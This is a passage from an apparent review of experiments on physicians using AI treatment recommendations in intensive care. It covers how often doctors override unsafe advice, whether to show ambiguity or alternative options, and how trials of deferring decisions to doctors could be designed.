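*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic of these experiments, which took place in a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin and a member of the research team playing the nurse. The 38 physicians each treated six patients, before and after seeing advice that the researchers had invented. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion.

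One of the four on-screen explanations described in words the action gap, which is how far the recommended action's value exceeded those of the alternatives. Eye-tracking worked for 19 physicians, who paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones but no more attention to their explanations. Physicians apparently recognised the extreme doses on their own. Few would recognise a mistake for patient B this way, because fluids and a vasopressor are both ordinary treatments.

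Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. If a system defers to whoever is on duty, that doctor may then consult a senior one, and the hospital should count the senior doctor's time too.

### Whether to show ambiguity

The main argument for showing ambiguity is that doctors will rely less on weak advice. The experiments give little support for this when the display is a list. Physicians in the 2026 study followed poor lists as readily as good ones, but adjusted poor single recommendations. Players in the wildfire game of Straitouri and colleagues benefited from a shorter list of actions, but the researchers had tuned the list using players' results and let players choose only from it.

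The argument from patient preference is stronger for ties such as patient A's, although none of these experiments tested it with patients. The trial by Altinger and colleagues at least suggests that doctors will take up alternatives a system offers.

The objection with the most direct evidence is that clinicians anchor on the listed options. The evidence that alternatives add to workload is more limited. Clinicians found cases harder with alternatives on the screen, and some physicians disliked conflicting options, but Nagendran and colleagues found no significant difference in how long doctors took with and without advice.

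Too much trust in unflagged advice could do more harm than either. Suppose 1,000 recommendations include 100 errors, and doctors catch 60 of them without flags. With flags, they catch 90% of flagged errors but only 30% of unflagged ones, because they assume the system would have warned them. If the flags cover 70 of the errors, doctors miss 28 instead of 40. If the flags cover only 40, doctors miss 46. In this invented case, flags have to cover more than half of the errors to reduce the number missed. None of the experiments mixed flagged and unflagged advice, so they don't show how much less carefully doctors would check unflagged advice.

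*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* gave clinicians written cases with a correct recommendation, an incorrect one or none, and showed a list of the top five antidepressants next to the highlighted choice. A similar design could test whether flags help clinicians by varying both whether the advice is right and whether it carries a warning.

Until such results exist, the evidence favours a simple display. A long ranked list for every patient has the least support. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct information first and letting doctors open further options. For A, the system could state that fluids and a vasopressor give about the same survival, then list their different side effects. For B, it could state that the records can't show which treatment is better and name the scan that might. For C, it would show one treatment.

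### Testing deferral on real patients

None of these experiments tested a message that handed the decision back to the doctor, and none involved the care of real patients. The studies of deferral described earlier don't include a prospective trial of a treatment policy either. Zhao calls prospective evaluations in this field scarce, which doesn't rule out such a trial. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues mentioned an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician, but evaluating a policy that always names a treatment would not test deferral.

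Results from past records are a poor substitute for testing in use. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for sudden kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in use. Zhao recommends starting with tests at other hospitals, then silent deployment, in which the system runs without showing its output, and then limited use and a controlled study. During the silent stage, a hospital could count the flags, see how often they repeat for the same patient and compare doctors' decisions with the withheld recommendations.

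A controlled study could then randomise flagged patients, showing doctors the deferral for half of them and the policy's recommendation for the other half. It would also have to follow unflagged patients to find out whether doctors had stopped checking the advice for them. If deferral raised survival from 0.66 to 0.69, as in B's invented case, the study would need about 3,800 flagged patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one patient in ten flagged, that would require about 76,000 admissions. A first trial will therefore probably have to measure something more frequent than death, such as time to a stable blood pressure.
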